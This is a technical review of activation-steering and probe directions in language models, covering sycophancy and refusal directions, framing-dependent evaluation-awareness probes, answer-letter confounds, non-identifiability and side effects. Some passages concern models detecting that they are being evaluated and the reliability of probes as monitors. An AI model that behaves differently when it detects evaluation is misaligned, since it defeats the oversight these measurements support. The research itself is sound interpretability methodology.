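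The method found parts of a direction for "unsafe" responses that related to topics such as hacking and explosives. Another part made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claim that a request involved illegal or unethical activity, which is typical of a refusal. The network can only add its vectors, so this part had contributed positively to the unsafe side. The label "unsafe" therefore covered both dangerous content and objections to it. However, many of the other parts are subjects that the dataset happens to contain, and listing them does not explain how the model comes to give an unsafe answer.

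The split also depends on the method. The researchers replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, which finds the axes along which the differences are largest, and got parts that were about as consistent but had different meanings. At layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder gave four usable parts, including one for hacking and one for explosives. Singular value decomposition gave a single part, which made the model use the word "online". Adding units to the autoencoder produced more and finer parts, so the number of parts is partly the researcher's choice. Each part is better treated as a candidate that needs its own contrast.

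### Projecting one behaviour out of another

If two directions overlap, a researcher can remove the overlap by projection. With $u$ for the second direction scaled to length 1, the first becomes

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

The result is orthogonal to $u$. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a version of this method as a check. For each of three behaviours, they collected the directions from all their datasets and removed the components of the activations along those directions. In the later layers, the AUROC for a behaviour fell sharply only when they removed its own directions, and steering stayed selective when they removed the directions for the other two behaviours.

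Projecting one direction out of another is less useful when the two nearly coincide. In early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement have a cosine of 0.99, so projection leaves only about 14% of the vector's length. The remainder may be mostly noise, and the removed part may have been the agreement that both behaviours need.

A more serious limit is that directions at right angles can still affect the same behaviour. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character prefers owls and acacia trees, another is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and a third explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents did not make the model show the second behaviour of any pair. The researchers then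 built a steering direction for the first behaviour alone, for example from answers favouring owls and answers favouring other animals.

Adding this direction also produced the second behaviour, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers for the three characters. The researchers suspected that the directions for the two behaviours overlapped, so they projected the second out of the first at each layer. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers, so the projection clearly did not remove the link. The behaviour did not appear when they steered a model that had never seen the documents. These percentages are the highest over many layers and steering strengths, with only ten test questions per behaviour, so the small changes after the projection mean little.

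This is probably because projection acts at only one layer. A later layer that links owls with acacia trees can still add acacia-related content in response to the owl direction. Hahm and colleagues created these links deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training creates similar ones. Their result still shows that removing one direction from another doesn't guarantee independent behaviours.

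### When a mixed direction is good enough

A developer might not care how many processes a label covers, as long as the direction detects or controls all of them, and there is good evidence that it can. In Llama, the two kinds of sycophancy had nearly unrelated directions, yet the probe trained on half of each reached an AUROC of 0.92 on both. Vennemeyer and colleagues also cite a mathematical result that a difference of means overlaps with every linear encoding consistent with the labels, which would explain why broad sycophancy directions steer models successfully.

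That guarantee applies to the labelled examples as a whole, so it can fail for a minority. Suppose again that a share $p$ of the pairs is of the first kind, that $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equally long, and that their cosine is $c$. The mixed direction scores the second kind of behaviour higher when it is present only if

$$(1 - p) + p\,c > 0$$

With the cosine of −0.415 between affirmative and negated truth, a mixed direction ranks negated statements backwards once more than about 71% of the pairs are affirmative, although its average accuracy may still look fine. With Llama's cosine of −0.11, the limit is about 90%. A mixed direction is therefore adequate for detection if the researcher includes reasonable numbers of each kind and checks the results for each separately, or if the kinds nearly share a direction, as in Gemma.

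Mixing several processes in one direction is a bigger problem when the direction is used to control the model's behaviour. Baez and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama without producing too many answers that were neither sycophantic nor a proper defence of the earlier position. The lowest rates they reached with one combined direction were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. Using two directions, each with its own strength, lowered these to 9% and 7%. Part of this gain may come from having more combinations of strengths to try, but halving the rate for opinions is substantial.

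Broad directions can still steer strongly. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits and got an average trait score of 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 with prompting. Across all 50 behaviours they tested, however, steering cut the average coherence score to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. They tried some very strong settings, which probably account for much of the loss, and the experiment does not show whether mixed directions caused any of it.

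The mixture matters most when a developer wants to reduce one component and keep another. Subtracting a sycophancy direction that includes agreement in general could make a model less willing to confirm true claims. If the direction consists mostly of praise, subtracting it could reduce flattery while the model still accepts false claims. A single sycophancy score could hide either result, so the developer has to measure praise, agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims separately after steering.

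## Whether the direction survives a change of wording

A researcher who has matched the prompts and narrowed the behaviour to one process still has to choose the wording. A prompt could present a task as a test by describing a monitored trial, a leaderboard or a certification, and the subtraction method gives no reason to prefer one. The researcher picks one, builds a direction from it and calls it "the evaluation direction". Anyone who uses that name assumes that many other wordings would have given nearly the same direction.

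### Mistaking a sample of stimuli for all of them

Psychologists who study language met this problem with words. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read verbs more slowly than nouns, and times 1,000 people on the same ten nouns and ten verbs. Reading times differ from word to word, say with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. Even if nouns and verbs in general take equally long, the averages for the two lists will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

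$$\sqrt{\tfrac{40^2}{10} + \tfrac{40^2}{10}} \approx 18 \text{ ms}$$

With 1,000 people, the researcher measures this chance difference very precisely, and it will probably be significant in an ordinary test across people. These twenty words do differ, but the result doesn't show whether nouns and verbs differ in general. The researcher needs more words to find that out, because timing more people only makes the wrong conclusion look more secure.

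According to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it widely known in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Statisticians call a factor random if its levels are sampled from a larger population that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and fixed if only the levels in the experiment matter. In simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that the usual tests, which treat either the words or the people as fixed, can in extreme cases give false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

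The error persisted in brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* mentions only two earlier papers that discussed random variation between stimuli in functional MRI. *The generalizability crisis* makes the same criticism about tasks and research sites, which psychologists also rarely treat as samples even when they clearly intend to generalise beyond them.

Treating the prompts as fixed is sometimes correct. A developer who steers with a single vector they have already tested doesn't need to know whether other prompts would have produced a different one. The wording matters once a researcher names the direction after the behaviour or uses it to compare models.

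### Thirty-six contrasts around the same tasks

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested the assumption on evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then wrapped each around the same task texts. Subtracting the activations for each ordinary-use framing from those for each evaluation framing gave 36 directions for each of ten small open models. Because the task texts are the same, only the framing can make these directions differ.

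Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.375, or an angle of about 68 degrees. Noël had averaged the activations over all the prompt's tokens, including those of the framing, so the framing's own words might have dominated the directions. Using only the last token gave similar cosines, 0.984 within a pair of framings and 0.352 between pairs.

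The agreement of 0.9995 between separate halves of the tasks is almost no evidence about other wordings, because every prompt on one side begins with the same framing. A single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the direction from all the tasks. In a contrastive set that another researcher had released, where the items vary in form, a single item gave a cosine of just 0.138, although separate halves of the set still agreed at 0.931.

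Noël also divided up the variation in the directions. About 27% was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. These shares explain the average of 0.375. Of the 35 other directions that any one direction can be compared with, five share its evaluation framing, five share its deployment framing and 25 share neither. If the shares simply add up, the average cosine should be

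$$\frac{5(0.27+0.40) + 5(0.27+0.32) + 25(0.27)}{35} \approx 0.37$$

Two researchers who choose both framings independently should therefore expect a cosine nearer 0.27.

However, the framings differ in more than wording. One evaluation framing describes human supervisors watching a live session, while others describe a benchmark, a scoring rubric or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). The deployment framings range from a private chat to an agent halfway through a job. A model may well represent being watched and being scored differently, in which case some of the disagreement arises because "evaluation" covers several situations. Directions from true paraphrases would probably agree better, but researchers who publish an evaluation direction choose among scenarios as different as these, so they can't rely on that agreement.

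### A trend that changes sign

Researchers have used such directions to test whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated. They score how well a direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones by how far its AUROC is from 0.5, at the layer where that distance is largest. A score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. Noël computed this score on 400 prompts from an existing dataset, for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All three rows below use the same evaluation framing, a monitored trial.

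| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| System answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could report that awareness rises with size, falls with size or is unrelated to it, depending on how the prompts describe the model's ordinary work. Across the 36 pairs of framings, the correlation between awareness and size was positive in 21 and negative in 15. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within the range of these 36. The choice of framing could explain their disagreement, but the two studies also tested largely different models.

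Four points are very few for a correlation. In the bottom row, the smallest model alone produces the negative trend, since the other three scores are practically equal. Even if the slopes were random and equally likely to be positive or negative, both signs would have an 83% chance of appearing under every one of the six evaluation framings, so their appearance is not evidence that the framing is responsible. Noël's better evidence comes from splitting the 400 prompts in half and computing all 36 slopes on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using only half the prompts, so the trend on these four models depends reproducibly on the framing. Both signs also appeared in two later series of models, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, with sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The trends there were more often positive, in 67% and 83% of the pairs of framings.

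### How reliable is the score?

Noël uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to measure how far such a score can be trusted. When several examiners mark students' essays, for example, each mark depends on the student, on how severe the examiner is, and on how that examiner responds to that student's style. The marks are meant to measure the students. The examiner is a facet, a feature of the measurement that could have been different, and so is the essay topic. The theory estimates how much each source contributes to the variance of the marks, then predicts how reliable the marks would be with more examiners or topics.

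An examiner who is equally severe with everyone does not change the ranking of the students. Examiners who disagree about which students are good do change it, and this disagreement is an interaction between student and examiner. In Noël's experiment, the models take the place of the students, the framings that of the examiners, and blocks of test items that of the topics. The reliability of a ranking based on $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of items is

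$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mw}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ are the variances from the interactions of model with framing and model with items, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.80.

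On the Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. With a single framing, the reliability was 0.018. Noël's results imply that if the variance between models is 1, the interaction with framing is about 46, the interaction with items about 3.4 and the remainder about 33. With one framing and the four blocks of items in the experiment,

$$E\rho^2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 33/4} \approx 0.018$$

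Adding items shrinks only the last two terms, so even with unlimited items the reliability is only $1/(1+46)$, or about 0.02. Adding framings shrinks both the 46 and the remainder. Ten framings would give a reliability of about 0.14, and unlimited framings would give $1/(1 + 3.4/4)$, or about 0.54. That is still below 0.80 because the models also respond differently to different items.

The coefficient can be low because the models differ little, even if the score is a good measure. Averaged over all framings, the four models' scores differed by only 0.023, so the models may be about equally aware, or equally unaware, of being tested. Reliability with a single framing was higher for the Qwen3 models, at 0.067, and for the OLMo-2 models, at 0.263, where differences between models accounted for 13% of the variance. The framing interaction is larger than the variance between models in all three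 series, but the exact coefficients depend on which models are included and how varied the framings are. Noël wrote all the framings, and a set of close paraphrases would have given a smaller interaction.

Besides varying the framing, Noël tried 12 ways of computing the score. All of them fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to drop blank tokens. The choice among these methods accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

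### A control direction with nothing to detect

A score of 0.2 would be impressive if a meaningless direction scored zero. To find out what such a direction scores, Noël took 204 pairs from the released contrastive set and randomly reversed the sign of some differences before averaging:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random}$$

Assigning random signs to the paired differences removes any consistent difference between the two sides but keeps the prompts, layers and scoring the same. These control directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores across four models, each tested with two prompt formats. The published score beat the control by at least two standard deviations for one model in one format and for two other models in the other format.

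Meaningless directions score well partly because the score takes the best layer and ignores the sign, so chance alone pushes it above zero. The scoring prompts also make the task easy, because the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. Devbunova's format experiment exposed the same confound. A classifier that used only word counts, trained on other labeled prompts, separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. The difference is so large that almost any direction in the model's activations will pick up some of it.

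This weakens Noël's finding about model size. If the score mostly reflects the format of one set of prompts, its trends might be steadier on a better set. The cosines of 0.9995 and 0.375 are more reliable because Noël computed them without the scoring prompts.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Multiple-choice datasets vary the question from pair to pair, so their activation differences vary more across pairs than Noël's do. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how this affects steering. It used two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each input, the researchers took the model's raw score (logit) for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit for the other answer. They then measured how steeply this difference rose as they added larger multiples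 of the direction.

The effect of steering varied widely between inputs in all 40 datasets. In several datasets, steering pushed almost half of the inputs away from the intended answer. Some of this variation depended on the answer letter. The corrigibility direction worked better when B was the corrigible answer, and a direction for self-awareness worked better when the intended answer was A. The researchers had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, but balancing the letters cannot stop the effect of steering from depending on the letter.

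On the other hand, the directions survived new instructions fairly well. Tan and colleagues added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and steered with directions from different prompts. Datasets that had steered well before the change usually still did, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the effects were weaker on average. The results for the two models were also similar, which suggests that success depends mostly on the dataset. (For other kinds of steering, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found large differences across 36 models.)

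To find the cause, Braun examined the activation differences in 36 of these datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. The more closely the 250 differences in a dataset pointed along their average, the more strongly the direction steered the model and the fewer inputs moved the wrong way. In the datasets that steered best, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average. In the worst, they were more than four times as long, because differences pointing in different directions largely cancelled out when averaged.

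These ratios show how weak the agreement is. Suppose that every difference has length $L$ and that their mean cosine with the average $v$ is $\bar c$. Then

$$\lVert v\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i \cdot v = L\,\lVert v\rVert\,\bar c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar c = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{L}$$

A ratio of 2 therefore corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.5, and a ratio of 4 to 0.25. With many pairs, the average cosine between two differences is about $\bar c^2$, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. So even in a dataset that steers well, the differences from two questions are typically about 75 degrees apart.

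The average can still be very stable. With $\bar c = 0.25$, two independent sets of 250 pairs should give directions with a cosine of about 0.94. A researcher who checked only this agreement would conclude that the pairs had identified the behaviour well, even though the direction would fit few individual questions closely.

The average steering effect can be misleading in the same way. If steering moves 70 inputs by 3 logits towards the intended answer and 30 inputs by 2 logits away from it, the average is +1.5 logits even though 30% of inputs moved the wrong way. This example is invented, but Braun found similar results. Between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on how the training prompts were written, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

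### Seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviour

Braun also built directions for each dataset from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples and a filled-in answer. Directions built from 200 to 500 pairs of the same kind had cosines above 0.99 with one another, but cosines between directions from different kinds ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Part of this gap arises because Braun recorded the activations at the answer if it was filled in and at the end of the question if it was not. Even among the kinds with a filled-in answer, though, cosines were as low as 0.25.

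All seven directions moved the answers the intended way on average, despite differing so much, and none was clearly the best. Mostly the same datasets steered well whichever kind of prompt Braun used, although the individual inputs that responded often differed. Braun concludes that the prompts give different linear approximations to a single, more complicated representation, and that reliability depends more on the behaviour than on the wording. That is plausible, but all the tests used questions in the style of the filled-in format, so they may have missed differences that would appear in conversation. And if two directions nearly at right angles steer about equally well, there is little reason to call either one *the* representation of the behaviour.

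Among the seven kinds, adding an instruction made the pairs agree much more but did not make steering noticeably more reliable. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to give a direction whose cosine with the full direction was above 0.95 in most datasets. The pairs agreed because they all contained the same instruction, much as Noël's all contained the same framing. Agreement is more informative when the pairs have little text in common.

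Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how much the effect of steering depends on the individual input. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 1.4 million steered responses, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A response counted as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Results varied greatly with the concept and the steering strength, and less with the prompt. Steering with difference-of-means directions succeeded 16% to 22% of the time, averaged over a range of strengths that included many that were too weak or too strong. The best strength varied so much between concepts that a single setting would fail for many of them.

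### What more pairs can and cannot fix

An average over pairs can be wrong because it includes too few questions or too few wordings, and more pairs in the same wording help only with the questions. Suppose that $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance between pairs within a wording. If a researcher uses $K$ wordings with $N$ pairs in each, the expected squared error of the direction is

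$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{KN}$$

Suppose the variance between wordings, $\sigma_u^2$, is 1 and the variance between pairs within a wording, $\sigma_e^2$, is 10. With 250 pairs in one wording, the error is $1 + 0.04 = 1.04$. Using ten times as many pairs lowers it only to 1.004. Spreading the same 250 pairs evenly over 25 wordings lowers it to $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$ without any extra runs of the model. The 25 wordings must be a fair sample of those the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, so small variations on one prompt are not enough.

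Part of $\sigma_e^2$ is real variation between questions, which counts as noise only when estimating the average. A model's activations are repeatable, so two questions that give different activation differences do affect the model differently. Using more pairs averages this variation out of the estimated direction, but a new question will still have its own difference, and even a perfectly estimated average may steer the model the wrong way on that question.

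## Whether successful steering shows what a direction represents

Many researchers treat steering as the decisive test of a direction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The direction came from pairs that differ in a behaviour.
2. Adding the direction to the model's activations produces more of that behaviour.
3. So the direction represents the behaviour.

The two premises support each other. A difference between prompts might be something the model never uses, and a vector found by trial and error might increase agreement for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. But it would be quite a coincidence if a vector computed from sycophantic and neutral text increased sycophancy but was unrelated to it.

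Steering also provides causal evidence, which a probe alone can't. A probe can succeed on information that the model hardly uses, as Zou and colleagues' best utility probe seemed to. When researchers steer, they keep the prompt fixed and only add the direction to the activations, so they know that the addition caused any difference in the output. A difference shows that later layers respond to the direction and that their response affects behaviour.

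*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides good evidence for the second premise. Raj built difference-of-means directions for seven behaviours in four models, chose the layers and strengths on one set of questions, and tested them unchanged on another. Across 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the answer matching the behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction on the new questions, almost exactly as much as on the questions used to choose the settings.

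Raj compared these directions with three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions computed from the same pairs but with the two sides randomly swapped before averaging, and random directions scaled to disrupt the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. The average effect of each kind was close to zero, so the results don't come from just pushing the model hard in an arbitrary direction.

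The swapped pairs are the most informative control, but like Noël's control directions, they lose the confound $k$ along with the behaviour $b$. A real direction that outperforms the swapped ones must contain something consistent that affects the answers, which could be $b$ or $k$. Raj likewise cautions that a specific effect does not make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour.

### When the effect follows the answer letter

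In a multiple-choice test, steering counts as increasing a behaviour if it raises the score of the letter assigned to that behaviour. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether steering raises the score of the letter itself or of what it stands for. They used NormBank, a collection of social norms in which the same behaviour in the same setting can be taboo, normal or expected, depending on the circumstances. They paired circumstances that called for different labels, and in every prompt A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected.

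They recorded activations just before the answer. By then, a model that has judged a behaviour to be expected is also about to write C, so the average difference can include both the judgement and the letter.

Gao and colleagues then kept the direction, layer and strength fixed and reassigned the letters on new questions. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a direction that represents "expected" should favour A, while one that represents the letter should still favour C. The table shows how much steering widened the log-likelihood gap between the target answer and the contrasting answer. The figures are averages over four models and three contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length.

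| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The original assignment alone cannot show where the 4.63 comes from, but the other rows allow a rough division. Suppose that steering raises the original target letter by $L/2$ and lowers the letter contrasted with it by $L/2$, does the same to the two meanings with $M/2$, and that these contributions add. Averaged over the three contrasts, the expected effects are

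| Assignment | On the letters | On the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $L + M$ | $L + M$ |
| All three letters change meaning | $L - M/2$ | $M - L/2$ |
| Two letters trade meanings | $L$ | $M$ |

Setting $L = 3.6$ and $M = 1$ fits the averages well. These values give 4.6 for the original assignment. They give 3.1 and −0.8 when all three letters change meaning (measured averages 3.04 and −0.65), and 3.6 and 1.0 when two letters trade meanings (measured averages 3.63 and 0.92). By this estimate, nearly four fifths of the original effect came from the letters. In the row with −0.33, the effect on the letters worked against the effect on the meanings, so that result doesn't show that the direction carried no meaning.

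In these prompts, C was also always the third option. To separate the letter from its row, Gao and colleagues combined the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3). In all four models, the effect depended more on the letter's place in its sequence than on its row. It also carried over from C to Z and 3, though more weakly. Three of the models favoured the original letter over the meaning, while Qwen favoured the meaning.

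They also looked for the part of the direction that produced the effect. For each prompt in a set, they calculated which small change to the activation would most raise one letter's score relative to another's. They kept the few axes, at most 16, that accounted for most of these changes. The part of the direction along these axes had only 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the letters, measured here in probabilities. The rest of the direction produced 1.0%. A vector of the same length built only from the calculated changes, without subtracting activations for different circumstances, had nearly twice the effect of the original direction.

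Since the researchers chose these axes for their influence on the letters, we would expect them to produce much of the letter effect. It is more surprising that the remaining 84.6% contributed almost nothing. That part of the vector may well represent social norms, but the high letter scores are not evidence that it does, because they came almost entirely from the chosen axes.

The result doesn't directly apply to every direction built from multiple-choice questions, because the original pairs here always matched each letter with the same meaning. Panickssery and colleagues varied which letter stood for the behaviour, which largely removes $L$ from the average.

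The balance between letter and meaning also varies with the layer and the task. On NormBank, with directions scaled to equal length, steering at middle layers affected the meaning more than the letter, while steering at later layers affected the letter more. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was larger under all five reassignments. On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, the meaning effect was larger under all five. This may be due to the layer rather than the dataset, because Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers there, where the meaning effect was also larger on NormBank.

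Open-ended responses have no answer letters to favour, so they provide another test of the objection. Gao and colleagues rebuilt the published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 models and had three language models grade 918 free-form responses. The refusal direction had raised the multiple-choice score considerably but did not increase refusal in the free-form responses (−0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy direction had lowered its multiple-choice score by 0.48 but raised sycophancy in the free-form responses by 1.11 points. The hallucination direction raised both its multiple-choice score and hallucination in the free-form responses.

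In open-ended answers, Raj also found the clearest effect for sycophancy. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score was 1.35 with the direction subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with it added. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the direction both raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. An effect that appears when steering in either direction probably comes from disrupting the model. The sycophancy result gives some support to the original argument, since a preference for a letter can't explain it.

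To answer this objection, a researcher should keep the direction fixed while changing the option letters, their order and the symbols, and then test the direction on questions without answer options. Comparisons with random directions can't replace these tests, because random directions won't reproduce a consistent preference for a letter.

### Many directions with the same effect

Even if steering changes the intended behaviour and not just the letter, other directions might have worked equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that they always exist. Let $o(h)$ be the model's scores for the next token, given an activation $h$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes in $h$ change those scores. For a steering vector $v$ and any vector $v_0$ that $J$ sends to zero,

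$$
\begin{aligned}
o(h + \alpha v) &\approx o(h) + \alpha Jv \\
Jv_0 &= 0 \\
o(h + \alpha(v + v_0)) &\approx o(h) + \alpha Jv + \alpha Jv_0 = o(h) + \alpha Jv
\end{aligned}
$$

The vectors that $J$ sends to zero form its null space. Adding any of them to $v$ gives a different direction with the same effect on the output, so we can't tell from the output which direction the model uses.

Two directions can have the same effect when used for steering but behave differently as detectors. Suppose that a model's output depends only on the first of two activation dimensions. Steering with $(2, 0)$ or $(2, 3)$ then has the same effect on the output. But an activation of $(1, 2)$ has a dot product of 2 with the first vector and 8 with the second. A developer therefore couldn't use the steering results to choose between them as monitors.

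The argument assumes that the model responds linearly to steering, which is reasonable only for small additions. $J$ also differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. $v + v_0$ is interchangeable with $v$ in general only if $Jv_0$ is zero, or nearly so, for every prompt. The algebra doesn't show that such a $v_0$ exists. Because a model's vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in an activation, $J$ might not map any nonzero vector exactly to zero.

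Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for unused space by measuring how activations vary over 200 prompts, and found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct occupy only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can span at most 200 dimensions, however many the model uses. Activations may also vary little along a direction that strongly affects the output, and the paper acknowledges that it has not shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those with little effect on the output.

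They also added random vectors at right angles to the steering direction for five traits, such as formality. The trait scores changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations when averaged over ten such vectors, which they count as negligible. But the vectors did affect the output. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding one of the same length as the sentiment direction shifted the next-token scores by 62.8, compared with 67.6 for steering itself. So these vectors were not in the null space, although they hardly changed the classifier's trait scores.

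The paper points out that replacing the steering vector $v$ with a random one shifted the scores further than adding a perpendicular vector $v_\perp$ to it. In Qwen, the smaller shift was 0.67 to 0.73 times the larger, which is about what geometry alone predicts. The vectors $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ are $\lVert v\rVert$ apart, while $v$ and an equally long random vector are about $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert v\rVert$ apart, so the ratio should be about 0.71 even if no direction is special. The ratios for Llama, 0.47 to 0.68, are slightly better evidence that the steering direction is special.

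For sentiment in Llama, the mean difference and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54, yet steering with them produced trait scores that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The scores would also be similar if neither direction had much effect, so the comparison is convincing only alongside the scores without steering.

Other experiments support the conclusion better. In the NormBank experiment, the part of the direction with 15.4% of the squared length had a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.154} = 0.39$ with the whole direction, yet the two had nearly the same effect on the letters. Braun's directions from seven kinds of prompt also moved answers the intended way on average, although some were nearly at right angles to one another.

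A given set of pairs yields exactly one difference of means, $v$, but successful steering with $v$ does not establish what $v$ represents. If $v$ consists of a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, successful steering is evidence about the first part only.

Venkatesh and Kurapath name three constraints that might single out one direction, but did not test them. Researchers could require the underlying features to vary independently, as some methods for separating mixed signals do. They could assume sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active in any one text. Or they could look for a direction whose relation to the behaviour stays the same in many settings. Each constraint adds an assumption about how the model represents features, so each would need its own evidence. Choosing the shortest vector with a given effect would also give a unique answer in the linear case,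 but nothing suggests that models tend to use short vectors.

Brain researchers have met a related problem called degeneracy, in which two or more structures can support the same function. Friston and Price describe patients who could still read after damage to either the left parietal cortex or a pathway through the left putamen and insula. A patient with damage to both had difficulty reading. Friston and Price had hoped to find the regions that are necessary and sufficient for a task by combining scans with studies of brain damage, but degeneracy meant that there might be no necessary region.

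Suppose two brain regions are each damaged in 20% of patients, independently of each other. If reading needs both regions, $1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 36\%$ of patients will have trouble reading. If either region is enough, only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ will, and a researcher who studied only patients with damage to just one region could easily conclude that neither region is involved in reading.

Degenerate directions, unlike those in a null space, each affect the output. If a model can use either of two directions to recognise flattery, adding either might produce more flattery, while removing only one might make no difference. Zou and colleagues' utility direction, which steered the model but wasn't needed for accuracy, would fit this pattern. To check, a researcher has to remove each direction alone and then both together. If performance drops only when both are gone, the model can use either,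 so it is a mistake to call one of them *the* representation.

### Side effects and the controls for them

Adding a direction may change many behaviours besides the intended one. If adding a "sycophancy" direction raises warmth as much as agreement, its name describes only one of its effects. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires and look for discriminant validity, meaning that an anxiety questionnaire, for instance, should track anxiety more closely than it tracks anything else.

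Ong and colleagues used a check of this kind when choosing prompts for their study of 67 behaviours. In a trial run, steering had to change the score for the intended behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as the score for any other. For example, a sycophancy direction that raised warmth by 0.5 points would have to raise agreement by at least 0.75. They applied this check only to prompt sets. They counted a direction as valid if it reliably moved its own behaviour's score the right way, whatever else it changed.

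Many of the valid directions also changed many other behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

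A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in these side effects. It ranged from short answers to ones in which the model took more initiative, gave more examples and explained more. Some directions with more specific names may therefore work partly by changing how much the model says. However, length explained at most 19% of the side effects, and about half of the significant ones remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

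If steering towards one behaviour also changes another, that doesn't prove the direction represents both. Later layers may link the two behaviours, as they seemed to in Hahm and colleagues' models. The effects Ong and colleagues measured were also often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap between the two directions cannot alone explain these opposite effects, because overlap is symmetric.

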